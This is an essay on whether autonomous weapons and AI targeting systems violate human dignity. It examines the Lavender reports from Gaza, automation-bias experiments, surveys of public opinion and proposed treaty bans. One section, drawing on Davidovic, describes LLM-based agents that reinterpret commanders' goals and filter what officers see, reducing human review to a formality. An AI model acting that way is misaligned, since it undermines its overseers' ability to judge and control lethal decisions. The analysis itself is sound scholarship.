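Suppose a landlord tells his agent to evict any tenant who falls three months behind on rent, and the agent evicts a widow the landlord has never heard of. The landlord evicted her, but he never considered her case, because he had decided only about a kind of tenant. The commander stands in the same relation to the five men, so Wood is right that a human decided, and his critics are right that nobody decided about those men in particular.

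Sparrow's claim that nobody decides was already doubtful for a missile this simple. Wood's argument is a much weaker objection to Koch and Leveringhaus, because someone who makes a rule in advance is not aware of the particular people it will kill and has no chance to relent.

On Wood's account, a person can also have meaningful control of a weapon while showing no regard for anyone. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of his weapon but uses it negligently and criminally. That may be right about control, because it stops the man from escaping blame. But the man has no idea whom he might hit, so meaningful control in Wood's sense cannot be enough for respect.

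In *Written Evidence* to the British Parliament, Enemark describes AI as a technology for replacing human control of a specific function with machine control. This is compatible with Wood's view, because the commander kept control of the policy but gave up the function of checking who was there. The dignity objection must be that a human should keep this function.

### When the intention gets lost on the way

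Sparrow worried that a machine with enough agency of its own could break the link between a commander's intention and the deaths. Wood denies that any machine has agency, but in practice both arguments depend largely on how predictable the weapon is. Sparrow's worry arises when the weapon's choice of targets becomes uncertain, and Wood's defence no longer applies if the user cannot reasonably foresee what it will do. The missile in the story is predictable enough to satisfy both.

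The case is harder if engineers trained the missile on thousands of images of hostile troops instead of writing the words "uniformed people carrying rifles" into it. The commander knows only that it recognises such troops very reliably. It kills the same five men. He still willed the deaths of enemy soldiers, but he cannot say whether the missile struck these five because of their rifles, the way they were spaced as they walked, or something else. Wood can reply that the commander knows enough if the tests were good. That secures his responsibility, but he could no longer tell the dead men's families why the missile picked them out, beyond saying that it is usually right. This explanation is lost even if the missile has no agency, so a weaker form of Sparrow's worry remains even if Wood is right about machines.

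In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in what would normally be a war crime. He argued that the designers may have warned that it could go wrong, the commander could not control which target it chose, and punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that nobody could justly be blamed, and that it is unethical to fight with weapons whose killings nobody can answer for. Other writers call this absence of anyone to blame the responsibility gap.

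Wood answers with the example of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. He doesn't intend to kill civilians, but he is responsible for taking the risk. The same is true of a commander who uses a weapon that he knows sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank. This closes the responsibility gap for foreseeable errors. For other errors, a state could make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, as many countries make dog owners liable for bites. We would then know whom to punish, but it would be odd to say that the commander had decided to attack those targets.

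The responsibility gap concerns wrongful deaths, but the five soldiers are killed lawfully. Liability rules would not meet Susienka's demand that somebody bear the moral weight of a correct decision.

The subtitle of Sparrow's later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, changes the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. Wood's limits are easiest to apply to one missile in one map square. If software also chose the square, the hour and the number of missiles, the commander's policy might be no more than an instruction to win. It would then be hard to call the resulting deaths extensions of his will, except in the weakest sense.

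### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Wood worries more about decision-support systems, which recommend targets but do not fire, than about autonomous weapons. He calls many of these systems "will-offloading" because their users tend to hand over their judgement and follow the recommendation. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that he will soon be unable to intervene, so he has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits. An officer who receives a list of recommended targets comes in after the software has done the analysis. If he simply defers to it, Wood says, he has become a cog, even though every strike needs his approval.

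The most commonly cited case comes from Gaza, and much of the evidence is anonymous testimony. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published with Local Call, current and former Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system that generated more potential targets than ever before. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* reported that a system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The list held as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, and a second program called "Where's Daddy?" helped the army strike them at home at night with their families.

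An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that he was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) adds that +972 put the system's error rate at 10 per cent.

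The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. A few days later, according to UPI (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using the software to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary, the military says that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

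Part of this disagreement is about what to call the software. The military could be right that Lavender is a database, and its critics right that officers used it as a target list. Outsiders cannot establish how long officers spent on each name or what they looked at. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection, though it interprets the evidence as showing that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

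If the source was right about the 20 seconds, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would be on it by mistake, and checking whether each person is male would find only a few of them. That would be terrible, but it is a problem of accuracy, which a better database would fix.

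It is hard to see how an officer showed any more respect for the dignity of the men Lavender had correctly identified by looking at their names. A sensor could check that a target is male, and the check adds only one more feature to a target profile. The officer approved the target but contributed very little information.

The 20 seconds only partly explain this. The soldier in the hand-picked version may need less time than that to recognise five armed men in enemy uniform, but he sees for himself what makes them targets, and he would also see if one of them were carrying a stretcher. An officer who never opens the intelligence sees only that the software has marked someone as a target. He knows who the man is, and perhaps where he sleeps, which is far more than soldiers usually know about an enemy, but he still hasn't considered whether to kill him.

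In The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist Anthony Pfaff first argues that people who act on the output of a decision-support system keep their respect for those affected, because a human still decides. He then doubts this, since the machine has taken over some of the deciding. In a note, he suggests that whoever decides to harm someone should consider reasons not to, and that a machine which picks out relevant factors takes into account only reasons to harm. A target list has this fault almost by design, because it includes the reason a man is on it but leaves the officer to think of any reason to take him off.

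### Why people agree with the machine

An army might answer that it will tell its officers to take the list less seriously. This is difficult because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output and stop looking for evidence that it is wrong.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges, which were always correct, in a simulated flight task. Some also had help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, about 65 per cent of responses followed it.

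The participants were students in a laboratory. Trained officers deciding whether to kill someone might be more careful, but they might also be more tired and have a superior asking for more targets. The experiment does show that giving people the correct information is not enough to make them use it. Wood thinks this happens partly because a recommendation that arrives first influences everything the person thinks afterwards.

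Automation bias matters for dignity even when every name on the target list is correct, though it is usually discussed as a source of mistakes. If an officer would have approved any name that appeared, his approval was not a judgement about the man it named. That man died because he was on the list, and the officer's presence made no difference to him. The officer does not have the excuse of being under fire, as a gunner who shoots at muzzle flashes does. An army that gives him a list and hurries him through it has set up the process so that his judgement does not affect who is killed.

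This challenges the usual ranking of the three versions. People who insist on a human in the loop will rank the approved-list version above the target-profile version, because an officer signed for each target. But a commander who spent a day deciding on the area, the profile and whether to attack at all has exercised more judgement than an officer who approved two hundred names in a morning. Wood calls this a difference in kind between the systems, but it seems better to call it a difference between users, because an officer can study a list carefully and a commander can accept a missile's factory settings without reading them. Wood accepts that design and training can make a decision-support system an aid to judgement.

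### AI agents further up the chain

In the cases so far, the officer could have opened the file. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that with some newer software, even a careful officer would step in too late. She is concerned with AI agents built on large language models, which can plan a task, use other programs and sensors to carry it out, and change the plan as they go. Armies want to use them for data fusion, which means combining drone video, intercepted calls, satellite images and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield.

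In her example, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent searches all available feeds, finds a little blue matching the hostage's clothes on three cameras, and identifies the truck most likely to hold the hostage. Older software could not have done this, because somebody would have had to program the goal in advance.

Davidovic picks out four features that make such agents useful and thinks each takes something away from the humans. The agents have initiative, so they decide when to look further and when to consult a person. They interpret messy information and their own instructions, including any about when to ask for help. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder these as things change, so the goal they end up pursuing may be slightly different from the commander's. They also remember earlier events, which can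 lead them to treat two situations differently even though they look the same to an observer.

She then sets a minimum standard that human judgement must help explain why an attack happened as it did. To show that a final sign-off can fail this standard, she imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out the video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges against an innocent man, but the police officer's omission explains why he was charged. A military officer who approves a strike based on what an AI agent chose to show him is in the prosecutor's position.

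The analogy works well for mistakes. It also explains why the approved-list officer cannot fix the problem by reading more slowly if everything he reads has passed through the agent. But human analysts have always filtered what commanders see, and people still regard a general who relies on a briefing as making decisions. The difference with agents is that no human has made the earlier judgements either.

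Her standard is less convincing as a test of respect. Suppose that in the hand-picked version an AI agent had chosen where to point the camera. The agent's choice would then explain why these five died and not another squad two miles away. But the soldier still saw the men, recognised them as enemy troops and could have let them go. If his attention to them counted as respect before, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count now. Dignity seems to require that someone judge the people about to die, and who or what brought them to his notice seems to matter less.

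Agents of this kind do pose a problem for Wood. A commander cannot extend his will through a system that reinterprets his instructions in ways he did not foresee, so by Wood's own standard the system would take over his will even if the weapon itself were perfectly predictable. It would also do what Sparrow feared, whether or not it was an agent in the philosophical sense.

How far armies have adopted AI agents is uncertain. Davidovic discusses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, but says there is no public evidence that it runs on a language-model agent. The American defence department's intentions are clearer. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department promised to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and soon afterwards one of its units announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles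 in plain language. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* notes that decision-support systems have also spread in Ukraine.

Davidovic says that the war on Iran in 2026 revealed how widely the American military was already using language models. She cites a March 2026 New York Times report that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault for a strike on a school in Iran. Democrats then asked the Pentagon what role AI had played, though their question does not establish that it played any. If AI did help to produce the target, an inquiry would need to know what the software showed people and left out, as well as who gave the order.

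### What control would need to include for dignity

Davidovic lists dignity among the reasons people have for wanting human judgement, alongside safety, responsibility and stable institutions. She advises governments to rely less on that judgement where it has become "window dressing", and to put more effort into testing and technical safeguards. This is sensible if the aim is safety, but it does not address the concern about dignity, because testing the software, however thoroughly, is not a judgement about the person it selects.

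Someone who cares only about accuracy should want whichever arrangement makes the fewest mistakes, and should remove human reviewers if they make the target list worse. The UN expert group's draft, as Davidovic quotes it, similarly calls for human judgement and control as a means of ensuring that the weapons comply with international law. Someone who cares about dignity may have to keep a reviewer who never changes a result, and must be ready to explain why that reviewer's time is worth paying for.

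To be worthwhile, human review of a target selected by a machine would have to be a real decision about the people concerned. The reviewer would have to know that he was deciding about human beings and have some view of them beyond the software's conclusion. He would need to look for reasons against the attack as well as for it. He would need enough time, and he would have to be free to say no without a superior asking why he had approved fewer targets. Afterwards he should be able to explain the decision as his own.

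An army could redesign the approved-list version so that the officer looks at the footage and intelligence and writes down his own view before the software shows him its recommendation. If this took ten minutes for each person, a list of 37,000 would need about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 officers. That is a modest demand on an army that can afford the bombs, and the army has little excuse for reviewing each target for only 20 seconds when the targets are particular people it has been tracking for weeks.

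The five soldiers crossing open ground would be out of sight long before ten minutes had passed. A video link and an abort command would let someone consider the men themselves for a few seconds, but would sacrifice much of what makes an autonomous weapon attractive, including its ability to work when the enemy jams the radio. Without the link and the abort command, Wood's limits can make the commander careful, predictable and answerable, but they cannot make him aware of these five soldiers, as Koch requires.

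In policing, even the most careful limits set in advance would not be enough, because the reason for killing a man does not exist until he threatens someone. Nobody can judge that reason beforehand, whether by writing a profile or by approving a list. In war, by contrast, a commander can know in the morning that enemy soldiers in a certain valley will be lawful targets at noon.

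## What surveys and experiments show about public attitudes

Sparrow's claim that killing by robot insults the enemy depends on people sharing that understanding, and surveys can help show whether they do. Public opinion also matters to lawyers because the law of war refers to the "dictates of public conscience". In polls, most people say they oppose autonomous weapons, but they may do so without finding the weapons insulting, for instance because they expect them to hit the wrong target.

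### How many people object

Sparrow relied on a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, she reported that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40 per cent who opposed them strongly. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, Carpenter (2013) found that people with military ties opposed them more than the general public did, and active-duty troops most of all, even though the weapons could keep soldiers out of danger. However, a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many active-duty troops.

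The polling company Ipsos has since surveyed people in many more countries on behalf of campaigners for a ban. In December 2018, 61 per cent opposed using the weapons in war, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Opposition reached 78 per cent in Turkey, while half of Indian respondents were in favour. In a further poll of 20,505 adults in 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, 62 per cent were opposed.

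The question, which Human Rights Watch (2021) prints in full, described weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention" and contrasted them with drones, whose targets humans select. It did not mention how accurate the weapons were, whether they would attack people or tanks, or what an army would use instead, so respondents had to make their own assumptions. A pacifist who objects to every weapon would also count as an opponent of these weapons.

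More recent polls show less opposition, though they asked different questions. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Opinion changed when respondents thought another country was developing them. Brookings found a similar shift in 2018, when support among American internet users for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 per cent if adversaries were already doing so. "AI-enabled" covers many weapons that humans control, so these figures are only a rough guide to views on delegating targeting decisions. Still, they fit poorly with the idea that people object to these weapons as an insult to human dignity, since few people would accept mutilating corpses because the enemy was preparing to do it.

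In early 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. It scored 4.31 in the United States and 5.06 in Taiwan. British respondents rated AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes as more appropriate, at 4.67. However, an officer may give such targets very little thought.

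The same people also rated their agreement with some moral statements. In Taiwan, average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable was 5.36 out of 7, so the typical respondent seems to have found the weapon both fairly appropriate and morally unacceptable. Some may have thought it wrong but necessary. Others may have distinguished between a defensive system that attacks "enemy units" and a robot that hunts people. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Whatever the explanation, agreement with a general principle does not reliably predict what people will accept. Respondents' belief that AI would benefit society predicted their view of the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as their moral opposition to lethal autonomy did.

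### What they object to

The Ipsos poll of 2020–21 asked opponents of fully autonomous weapons for their reasons and let them choose more than one. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 66 per cent of opponents said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fifty-three per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42 per cent that they would suffer technical failures, and 24 per cent that they would be illegal. Since 62 per cent of all respondents were opposed, about 41 per cent of the full sample gave the moral objection.

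It may also be too high, because choosing a reason from a list takes less conviction than thinking of one. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, described a choice between a drone with a human pilot and an autonomous one, and let people explain their preference in their own words. Most of those who preferred the pilot wrote about mistakes, such as a computer failing to tell civilians from insurgents. Some objected on principle, including one who wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Only eight of 216 people mentioned responsibility, although more than half of the opponents in the Ipsos survey had chosen lack of accountability from the list. Nobody used the word "dignity" or wrote about treating people as objects.

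Good Authority coded the reasons that 1,000 Americans gave for their views on autonomous weapons. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and hardly any thought that the weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians. That is Arkin's main argument for the weapons, and the public was apparently unfamiliar with it.

### When the machine is as accurate as the pilot

To find out whether people object in principle, researchers have to remove the other reasons for objecting. Horowitz (2016) began to do this in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* by repeating a version of Carpenter's question but giving some respondents more context, such as that the weapon would protect troops or work better than the alternatives. Opposition weakened substantially when the weapon was more useful than the other options. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public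 conscience* (2016), Carpenter disputed that such scenarios measure public conscience.

Her complaint has some merit. More people will approve of torture if the question includes a ticking bomb, but we would not conclude from this that the public has no objection to torture. Questions that mention benefits of the weapon are still useful, because they show how much people would give up to avoid it.

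Neither version separates objections in principle from concerns about accuracy, since someone who hears that a weapon works well may still assume that it makes more mistakes than a person. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka addressed this by telling some respondents that the human and the machine were equally accurate. They recruited 999 American adults online in June 2022 and described a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander who has learned of a suspected training camp in a village can send a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose program does. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

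Only 7 per cent of people given no information about that risk preferred the autonomous drone. The published odds ratios imply that this share was about 13 per cent among those told the two drones carried the same risk, 60 per cent among those told the piloted drone was modestly riskier, and 65 per cent among those told it was much riskier.

This is the best evidence that people's objection goes beyond accuracy, but it shows only how common the preference for a pilot is, not how strong. When the risk to civilians is equal, even people who only slightly prefer a pilot will choose one. A modestly higher risk to civilians was enough to make most people give up the pilot.

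About 40 per cent still chose the human pilot, and making his drone much riskier persuaded hardly any more of them to switch (the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant). Their choice did not depend on the number of mistakes, which is consistent with a principled objection, but they may simply not have believed the figures. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who were shown no figures, respondents guessed on average that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of hitting the wrong target, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted one. Even those who guessed that the risks were about equal tended to choose the pilot. That supports the idea of a principled objection better than the main experiment does, because these people were relying on their own beliefs about accuracy.

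Accountability made less difference. Telling respondents that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but those who said so were no less likely to prefer it.

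Both drones kept the commander's own troops out of danger, so a wish to protect them does not explain the results. The enemy were terrorists, though, and respondents may have had little sympathy for them, which might have affected the results. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this possibility in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, though support was highest in China.

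These studies ask about war, so they tell us little about whether people would accept a police robot that chose whom to shoot.

### From revulsion to disrespect

The survey of 1,037 Americans also bears directly on Sparrow's argument. Respondents compared the two drones on ethics and, separately, on human dignity. Forty-one per cent thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. Those who thought the program less ethical were more likely to choose the pilot, while those who thought it more undignified were not.

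Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did find some link with dignity when they questioned 836 of their original respondents again a month later. People who scored higher on a measure of concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, although the link disappeared among those who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. But one of the measure's three items was the statement that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Anyone who agrees with that will prefer a human pilot, so part of the link comes from how dignity was measured.

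This is a problem for Sparrow because an insult depends on people recognising it. If a gesture is rude in some country, most people there can say so. Sparrow could reply that "dignity" is an abstract word, and that respondents might have agreed if asked whether sending a robot shows contempt. He could add that a convention between enemies depends on what soldiers think, and the soldiers Carpenter surveyed were strongly opposed. Both replies are reasonable, but the first needs a survey that asks about contempt, and the second needs evidence that soldiers feel insulted and do not merely distrust the machines.

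Many people who oppose letting AI make life-or-death targeting decisions are worried about accidents and may not be repelled by the practice. Even those who are repelled may not regard such a killing as an insult. Public opposition therefore does not establish that most people are repelled, or that the practice is disrespectful.

Suppose most people did regard killing by machine as an insult. Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it, but they warn that many things besides moral truth influence opinion, and that ethicists should not let it decide the matter when no sound moral distinction supports it. This is too strict as a general rule about conventions. A visitor who takes off her shoes in someone's house shows him respect even if there is no good reason for the custom. Other conventions deserve no deference. For example, an army that thought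 it shameful to be shot by women could not expect its enemy to send only men.

A more sympathetic reply to Sparrow is that breaking a shared convention is a real but fairly weak reason against using the weapons. "Respect" can mean the basic regard that we owe to every person, from which many philosophers derive most of our duties, or it can mean keeping to the customs by which people show that regard. The customs matter because people matter, so they usually give way when someone's life is at stake, as when a paramedic keeps her boots on in a home where visitors normally take off their shoes.

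That seems right for a weapon that kills fewer civilians, and most respondents who read that the pilot was riskier chose it. But not every duty of this kind is weak. An army should not put its enemies' heads on poles even if that would end a siege a day early. The purpose of putting heads on poles is to show contempt, whereas the commander who launches a missile at five soldiers wants only to stop them. If his weapon saved no lives and was merely cheaper than sending a soldier, a convention against it might be reason enough not to use it.

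### Whether the revulsion will last

Sparrow admits that his argument would no longer hold if people got used to autonomous weapons. There is little sign of that so far in Ipsos polls, where opposition rose from 56 per cent in 2017 to 62 per cent in 2020, according to Stop Killer Robots. But hardly any respondents had encountered such a weapon, so the polls could not measure how familiarity would affect their views.

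Among people under 35, 54 per cent were opposed, compared with 69 per cent of those aged 50 to 74. If younger people keep their views as they age, opposition will shrink. But people may instead become more wary of such weapons as they get older, and a single poll cannot show which is happening. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who expect AI to benefit society are more willing to accept its military uses, which suggests that opposition could also fade as people get used to relying on AI at work. However, *Adopting AI* (2023) notes that support for riskier technologies such as self-driving cars has changed relatively little over time.

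If revulsion at autonomous weapons fades, that will not show that it was mistaken. Many people once recoiled from organ transplants, and we are glad they no longer do. Bombing cities appalled much of the world in the 1930s but was routine by 1943, and few people now think the later attitude was wiser. To tell which case autonomous weapons resemble, we would need a reason for or against them that does not depend on how people feel.

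## Whether the objection justifies a legal ban

Suppose there is such a reason, and the commander wrongs the five soldiers by leaving a missile to find them. That does not settle whether a treaty should forbid him to do it. The law fines a man for parking on a double yellow line but not for never visiting his dying father, even though the neglect is worse.

### What a ban needs besides a wrong

Lawmakers don't regulate the son's conduct, partly because they could not write down exactly what he owes. People drafting a weapons treaty face the same difficulty, because they have to describe what it forbids in words that engineers and junior officers can apply. "Do not treat your enemies as objects" is too vague for either group. A rule against weapons whose target profile represents people is much clearer, but it also has to forbid roughly the attacks that are wrong and permit the others.

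Other states must be able to tell when someone has broken the rule. This would be hard with Baker's weapon, which works either autonomously or by remote control, because the wreckage looks the same in both cases. Investigators might learn which mode was used from captured software or from the crew, but probably long after the attack. States do make treaties they cannot police well, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system. Such treaties depend on governments wanting to keep them, and a government is less likely to want to if it thinks the banned weapon wins battles.

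A ban may also lead to more civilian deaths, since troops might kill more civilians than an autonomous weapon would. An act that is normally wrong can be justified when it would save enough lives, but that exception is hard to write into a treaty. If the treaty let commanders use the weapon whenever they judged that it would save enough people, it would restrain hardly anyone, because commanders usually believe that their methods save lives. Lawmakers may therefore have to choose between a rule that forbids some justified uses and one that permits some unjustified uses.

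A ban on something that is often harmless can also be justified. We forbid drivers to go through a red light even at an empty junction, because people are bad at judging when it is safe. Similarly, states might ban a weapon that would wrong nobody when used carefully, if they expected many users to be careless. So a sound dignity objection may not be enough to justify a ban, and may not be needed for one either.

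### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life, and governments cannot suspend this right in wartime. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the covenant's negotiators understood arbitrary killings to include unjust ones as well as unlawful ones. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, said in 2019 that "inappropriateness" and "injustice" can make a killing arbitrary. An objector could therefore argue that killing the five soldiers was arbitrary because it violated their dignity, even though the commander obeyed the laws of war.

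But lawyers normally use the laws of war to decide which killings in an armed conflict are arbitrary. Human Rights Watch accepts that the rules of distinction and proportionality can be used for this, and the missile strike violated neither. To show that the deaths were still unjust, the objector would already need to have won the moral argument. The right to life therefore cannot help her win that argument, though it would give her conclusion legal force once she had won it.

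The Committee also said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, and that states should not develop or operate them unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts a demanding burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it is not a ban. A state could try to meet that burden with good test results. No test would show that a weapon had compassion, however, and the Committee's wording leaves it unclear whether a weapon without compassion could ever qualify.

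Human Rights Watch based its 2014 case on life, dignity and the right to a remedy. In its 2025 report, it adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy, and describes many of its concerns as "intrinsic and immutable". Most of these concerns look less permanent. Engineers might remove a bias against people with dark skin or people in wheelchairs, and the right to a remedy matters only after a violation.

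The privacy problem could get worse as the weapon improves. Human Rights Watch expects that developing and training the weapons would require mass surveillance, and an army that wanted fewer mistakes might collect even more data. But the same is true of decision-support systems. Dignity is the ground for a ban that most clearly applies to a perfect weapon, and Human Rights Watch says it would remain a problem even if machines learned to assess threats correctly.

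### Stricter rules for the police

Outside war, two sets of United Nations standards explain what the right to life requires of police. A 1979 code of conduct allows officers to use force only when "strictly necessary". Principles adopted in 1990 restrict firearms mainly to cases where someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Human Rights Watch summarises the standards as requiring that force be necessary and proportionate, and that lethal force also be a last resort.

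The paper argues that a machine would probably fail all of these tests. A video system may recognise a knife but misread the face or tone of voice of the man holding it. A machine could not talk him into putting the knife down, as an officer might. He might not know how to behave in front of a machine, and it could mistake his fear for aggression. These doubts are strong, but they depend on what machines can do, and a government that wanted to use such a weapon would have to answer all of them.

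Human Rights Watch's argument about protest depends less on errors. The group worries that people would stay away from a demonstration if they knew an autonomous weapon was policing it, especially under an abusive government. The weapon could deter them without firing. Riot police with rifles can frighten people away too, but they can also refuse to shoot, and protesters have sometimes counted on that.

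Existing law therefore comes close to forbidding a police weapon that kills on a profile match, so the dignity objection is least needed in policing, where it is strongest. A treaty could still stop companies from developing and selling such weapons, so that nobody would have to wait for a killing and then argue in court about whether it was arbitrary.

### The Martens clause

Lawyers who want moral objections to count in the law of war often turn to the Martens clause. Under this clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers a case. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and later treaties repeat it in slightly different words. The modern version mentions combatants as well as civilians, so the five soldiers could appeal to it.

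Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it means that a method of war is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, and judges can use it to interpret unclear rules. On a broader reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon that violated them would already be illegal and opponents would hardly need a new treaty to ban it.

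Campaigners usually argue more cautiously that killing by algorithm offends the public conscience and that this justifies making new law, as *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, describes. This argument needs evidence about what the public thinks, and surveys support it only in part, since many people drop their opposition when they read that the machine would endanger fewer civilians. The "principles of humanity" seem a better basis for the dignity objection because they do not depend on polls, but someone who doubts that the missile violated the soldiers' dignity will also doubt that it violated those principles.

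### Whether campaigners should lead with dignity

Rosert and Sauer think the Martens clause is worth using, but they worry that it leads campaigners back into legal disputes. They would rather put dignity first and the law second. Opponents of autonomous weapons adopted the landmine campaigns' argument that the weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer accept that this is true today, but they fear it will stop being true, because engineers may one day build a weapon that makes the distinction well.

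Rosert and Sauer expect an argument about protecting civilians to produce a weaker treaty than an argument about dignity. Governments could satisfy the first by confining the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas or a marked "kill box", which would leave soldiers there unprotected. An argument about dignity would cover soldiers too. Some critics call dignity vague, but Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war already rely on vague terms such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering".

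That reply is only partly convincing. Proportionality is vague in borderline cases, but armies have manuals on it and lawyers trained to apply it, and almost everyone agrees that destroying a village to kill one sniper violates it. There is no comparable agreement about when killing soldiers violates their dignity. People dispute even the case of the five soldiers, which should be a clear example if anything is.

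The history of landmines also suggests that an argument about protecting civilians can lead to a complete ban rather than partial restrictions. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines that switch themselves off after a few weeks as well as those that stay dangerous for decades. The states that joined it preferred a simple rule for all such mines, even though a technical fix existed. They could likewise ban all autonomous weapons if they distrusted the promised improvements or expected armies to misuse the weapons.

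Amanda Sharkey gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to use several reasons, with dignity as only one of them. She does think the word is useful to campaigners, and Rosert and Sauer quote her remark that calling something contrary to human dignity "evokes a strong visceral response".

The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Rosert and Sauer are willing to use any valid argument. Sharkey's approach suits diplomacy because governments can sign the same text for different reasons. Baker noticed that China's submissions to the expert group left out dignity, but a Chinese diplomat might still care about rebels getting these weapons. But the reasons do not all support the same text. A government that worries about faulty sensors may want to review the treaty when sensors improve, while one that objects to machine killing as such will want the treaty to be permanent.

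Campaigners have put other objections ahead of dignity. In a joint statement before the diplomatic conference of November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Human dignity appears once, in the statement's closing quotation, alongside the protection of civilians.

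### Four possible rules

Almost nobody in this debate wants to ban every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch proposes prohibiting those that work without meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulating the rest. The ICRC also wants both bans and limits. The table compares how four simplified rules would apply to the commander's missile, a gun like the Phalanx and the officer who approves a list. The last column gives the views about respect that best fit each rule.

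| Rule | Commander's missile | Gun that shoots down missiles | Approved list | Views that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | None of them needs a rule this broad |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Machine killing treats people as objects; only a moral agent may decide to kill |
| Limits on where, when and how armies use them | Allowed within the limits | Allowed | Allowed | Respect lies in how the weapon behaves |
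| Existing law only | Allowed if lawful | Allowed | Allowed | Dignity does not single out these weapons, and present rules are good enough |

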